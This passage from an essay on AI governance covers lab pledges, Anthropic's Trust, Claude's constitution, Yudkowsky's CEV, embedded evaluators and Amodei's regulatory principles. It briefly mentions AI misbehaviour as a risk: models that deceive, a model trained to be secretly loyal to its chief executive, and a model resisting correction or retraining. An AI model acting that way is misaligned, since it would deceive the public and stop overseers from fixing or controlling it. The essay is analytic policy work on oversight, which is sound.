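| Embedded evaluators | Nobody by law, though evaluators can report what they find | The lab | Partly, since autumn 2026 |

The promise in OpenAI's 2018 Charter applies when a safer project is close to building AGI. The company suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years. OpenAI has since published new statements of its principles, but it does not appear to have formally withdrawn the promise. It has never acted on the promise, and Saunders thought it mostly unrealistic.

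To act on the promise now, OpenAI would have to decide that a rival such as Anthropic was ahead, shared its values and was likely to succeed soon. Amodei has suggested that powerful AI could arrive within a year or so, which may meet the timing condition. But few companies will say that a competitor is both ahead and trustworthy, and in October Altman told his staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position. The promise would be more credible if an outside panel decided when it applied.

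Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, lets trustees with no financial stake in the company choose some of its directors. The number they choose was designed to grow to a majority of the board. A board chosen this way can dismiss the chief executive even if investors want to keep him. But the company also gave a large enough majority of shareholders the power to change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

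The trustees have real power, but it is slow and indirect. While the Trust existed, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so the trustees either accepted the change or failed to prevent it. They also depend on the company for most of their information. If they tried to remove a popular chief executive, the staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

### A model that refuses its maker

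Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, instructs the model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic wants a would-be dictator who replaces soldiers and officials with AI to still face refusals.

Claude is supposed to consider how someone is gaining power, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check them, and whether they are acting openly. These are sensible questions, but a model with only the information its users provide might mistakenly obstruct a lawful government or help with a coup that someone has divided into harmless-looking tasks.

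Anthropic can also change the instruction. The company wants Claude not to resist correction or retraining, because otherwise a model with bad values would be impossible to fix. A leader who wanted an obedient model could therefore train one. The constitution covers the general models Anthropic offers to the public, and the company says it trains some specialised models that don't fully fit it. Still, retraining takes time and involves engineers, any of whom might object, so the instruction makes a seizure of power harder to do quickly and in secret.

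The public has had a small part in writing such rules. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution. But Obsolete calls such exercises little more than market research, because companies decide whether to use what people tell them.

### Yudkowsky's plan for an impartial superintelligence

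In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky looked for a way to build a superintelligence without imposing its programmers' wishes on everyone else. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this would give him box B, because Fred would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do something similar for all of humanity. It would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would act on these wishes where they agreed, and do less where they conflicted or where it could not predict them with confidence.

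One of his aims was to give people no reason to fight over who builds the AI. He told readers they could advise him on what it should do, but said he would delete their names before reading the advice. Nobody could then tell him to hand them the world, so they would have to recommend a general policy. He also imagined members of al-Qaeda building the first superintelligence, convinced of their own goodness but afraid of ruining the future. They might ask what advice they would give an atheist American in the same position. They would not want him to build in his own values, which gives them a reason not to build in theirs.

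The argument works well against a founder who thinks her good values entitle her to build them into an AI. But the programmers would still have to decide whose wishes to include, how to predict what people would want if they were wiser, and how much agreement to require. Different answers could produce very different worlds. Nobody knows how to do the calculation, and improved versions of people might disagree about almost everything. Yudkowsky considered letting one person see the predicted result and veto it, but not change it. He warned that the whole proposal was provisional, and soon regarded it as outdated.

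It also does not resolve Estlund's objection, because even if the AI predicted people's wishes perfectly, they would not have agreed to let it act on them.

### Evaluators with a desk in the lab

Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who would watch a lab from inside. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him comparing such an evaluator to a food inspector. In his September essay, the better comparison is to bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside the bank's employees. The evaluators would check whether a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. They might notice a company training a model to be secretly loyal to its chief executive.

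Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the labs have not given them the full access of an employee, partly, he thinks, to protect intellectual property. Even an honest lab will face this problem, since an evaluator with full access could leak anything they see. Evaluators who depend on the lab's permission can't be sure of keeping their access after an embarrassing report, and they have no power to stop a dangerous training run.

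### Amodei's plan to bind everyone

Amodei presented embedded evaluators as the first of three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. He noted that the companies would need the government's help, because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. In the third, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states and verify that everyone was keeping it.

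He also explained why he changed his mind about slowing down. When people called for a pause in 2023, he thought researchers would have had little use for the extra time. The models of that period could barely act in the world or deceive anyone, and he compared studying them for signs of danger to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now considers current models an excellent source of evidence about what can go wrong. This is a good reason to value a delay more in 2026, but a delay in 2023 would also have helped lawmakers, who are still trying to catch up.

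In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei turned these ideas into five principles for American law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

1. Companies assess the risks of a frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private testers they have licensed, test the models. The authorities can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
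3. Independent evaluators work inside every frontier company.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency can extend the wait.
5. The authorities can stop the training or use of any model whose safeguards do not match its capabilities.

With these powers, an agency could stop a company that refused to stop itself, which no evaluator can do now. Amodei has good reason to want this. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that the public is in danger if even one company abandons its voluntary commitments. Anthropic dropped its own pledge earlier that year.

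Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. It postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, by at least six weeks, and Mynavi News reports that it will wait longer if its safeguards are not ready. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. If a lab finished a much better model every six months, a 14-day wait would take up about 8 per cent of the time between models, and a 90-day wait about half. The shorter wait gives researchers some time to study a model but does little to slow development.

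Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and want to pass a law on AI. The White House may resist.

Some critics think Amodei's plan is far too weak. Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. CBS News quotes Amodei as opposing a ban but being open to a mandatory "kill switch" for risky systems. Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but worries that a lab could satisfy the law with a risk report that reveals little. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every country and company joined it. The answer would show whether Amodei's main objection to a pause is that others would cheat, which inspections might solve, or that he wants AI soon.

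### Which governments?

A national law would leave one government in charge of the labs, which is why Amodei prefers joint oversight by several elected governments. He has not said how much power these governments would have. When CBS asked in September about giving up the technology, he said he didn't know about "handing over". He cited the nuclear arms agreements with the Soviet Union as a possible model for limiting the speed of AI development, but said he did not know whether this was possible.

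Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that such a coalition would be too narrow, because AI could harm people in every country. It proposes that the United Nations work with regional organisations and independent assessors, and give a prominent role to the states most exposed to biological attacks and hacking. It also says that the legitimacy of the body able to restrict the most dangerous systems should not depend on any single coalition. A wider body would have a better claim to decide for everyone, but some of its members would be dictatorships, and it might take longer to reach agreement.

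Obsolete points out that Amodei said joint governance would take years, though he thinks powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. If he is right about both, Anthropic or one of its rivals will have the technology before governments are ready. He has not said who would be entitled to give the AI orders in the meantime. Obsolete asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who built the first nuclear weapon and was merely open to letting governments have a say in its use.

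### Does regulation suit Anthropic?

Many critics suspect that Amodei wants rules because they would help his company. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* describes regulatory capture as an industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare before public welfare. Kinzinger thinks embedded evaluators might be a good idea, but says a rich company can afford the lawyers and compliance staff more easily than a start-up can. A safety rule can then protect the companies that are already ahead from competition. Kinzinger is also more suspicious when fierce competitors agree quickly, as Altman and Musk did with Amodei.

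Hot Air, a conservative site, adds that the outside auditors have such close ties to Anthropic that Amodei would be putting his associates in charge of his rivals. The site offers little evidence that Anthropic controls the auditors. But AI safety is a small field in which many people know each other and share donors, so evaluators' independence needs checking too. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators could also come directly from the government, which would partly answer the objection.

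David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, has made the most specific accusation. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports his claim that Anthropic's lobbyists want a law to cover every model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Today's leading models use about 10^27, a hundred times as many. Sacks argues that the 10^25 threshold would cover smaller companies, perhaps including a start-up that only adapts someone else's open model.

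If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training a model with 10^25 calculations would cost roughly $14 million, and training one with 10^27 would cost roughly $1.4 billion. Few small start-ups can spend $14 million on one training run. Some well-funded ones can, but they are not building the systems that Amodei warns about. Sacks's point about companies that adapt open models is more serious, because adapting one can cost very little.

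Amodei had replied to the general charge in an August post on X. He rejected the idea that we must choose between concentrating AI in a few hands through regulation and distributing it widely, and said that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a way to constrain corporations. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies not working at the frontier. His proposals would also bind Anthropic itself. He wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even when they have obeyed the safety rules, whereas a company that only wanted protection would have asked for immunity.

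But a rule that applies to every lab can still favour some of them. A waiting period hurts the leading lab more than others if its best model is the most useful for building the next one, but helps that lab if a rival was about to overtake it. The tighter limits Amodei demands on China's access to chips would weaken some of Anthropic's competitors, whatever their effect on safety. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the November essay. Investors evidently didn't expect the plan to ruin the company, though they may have been reacting to other news in the essay, such as Anthropic's success in replacing outside software with its own.

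A company's private requests are better evidence than its share price. In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft put Anthropic's published policy framework into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his explanation that the ideas about pacing were still too new. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

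A similar gap appeared in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047. Saunders recounts that Anthropic persuaded legislators to remove a proposed state office that could have hired experts to assess the risks of frontier models. The company said the office had too vague a mandate and might harm start-ups and innovation. Saunders points out that the office could only have advised the attorney general, and thinks a company that favoured building government expertise should have tried to improve it. He gives Anthropic some credit for later calling the amended bill feasible.

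This record is a reason for lawmakers not to let Amodei's company draft the rules, though it doesn't show that he is insincere about the danger. They could keep the parts of its proposals that restrain Anthropic and correct those that mainly burden others. California's current law, for example, uses a threshold of 10^26 calculations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If Amodei publicly asked Congress for similar limits, he would answer much of Sacks's objection with little loss of safety.
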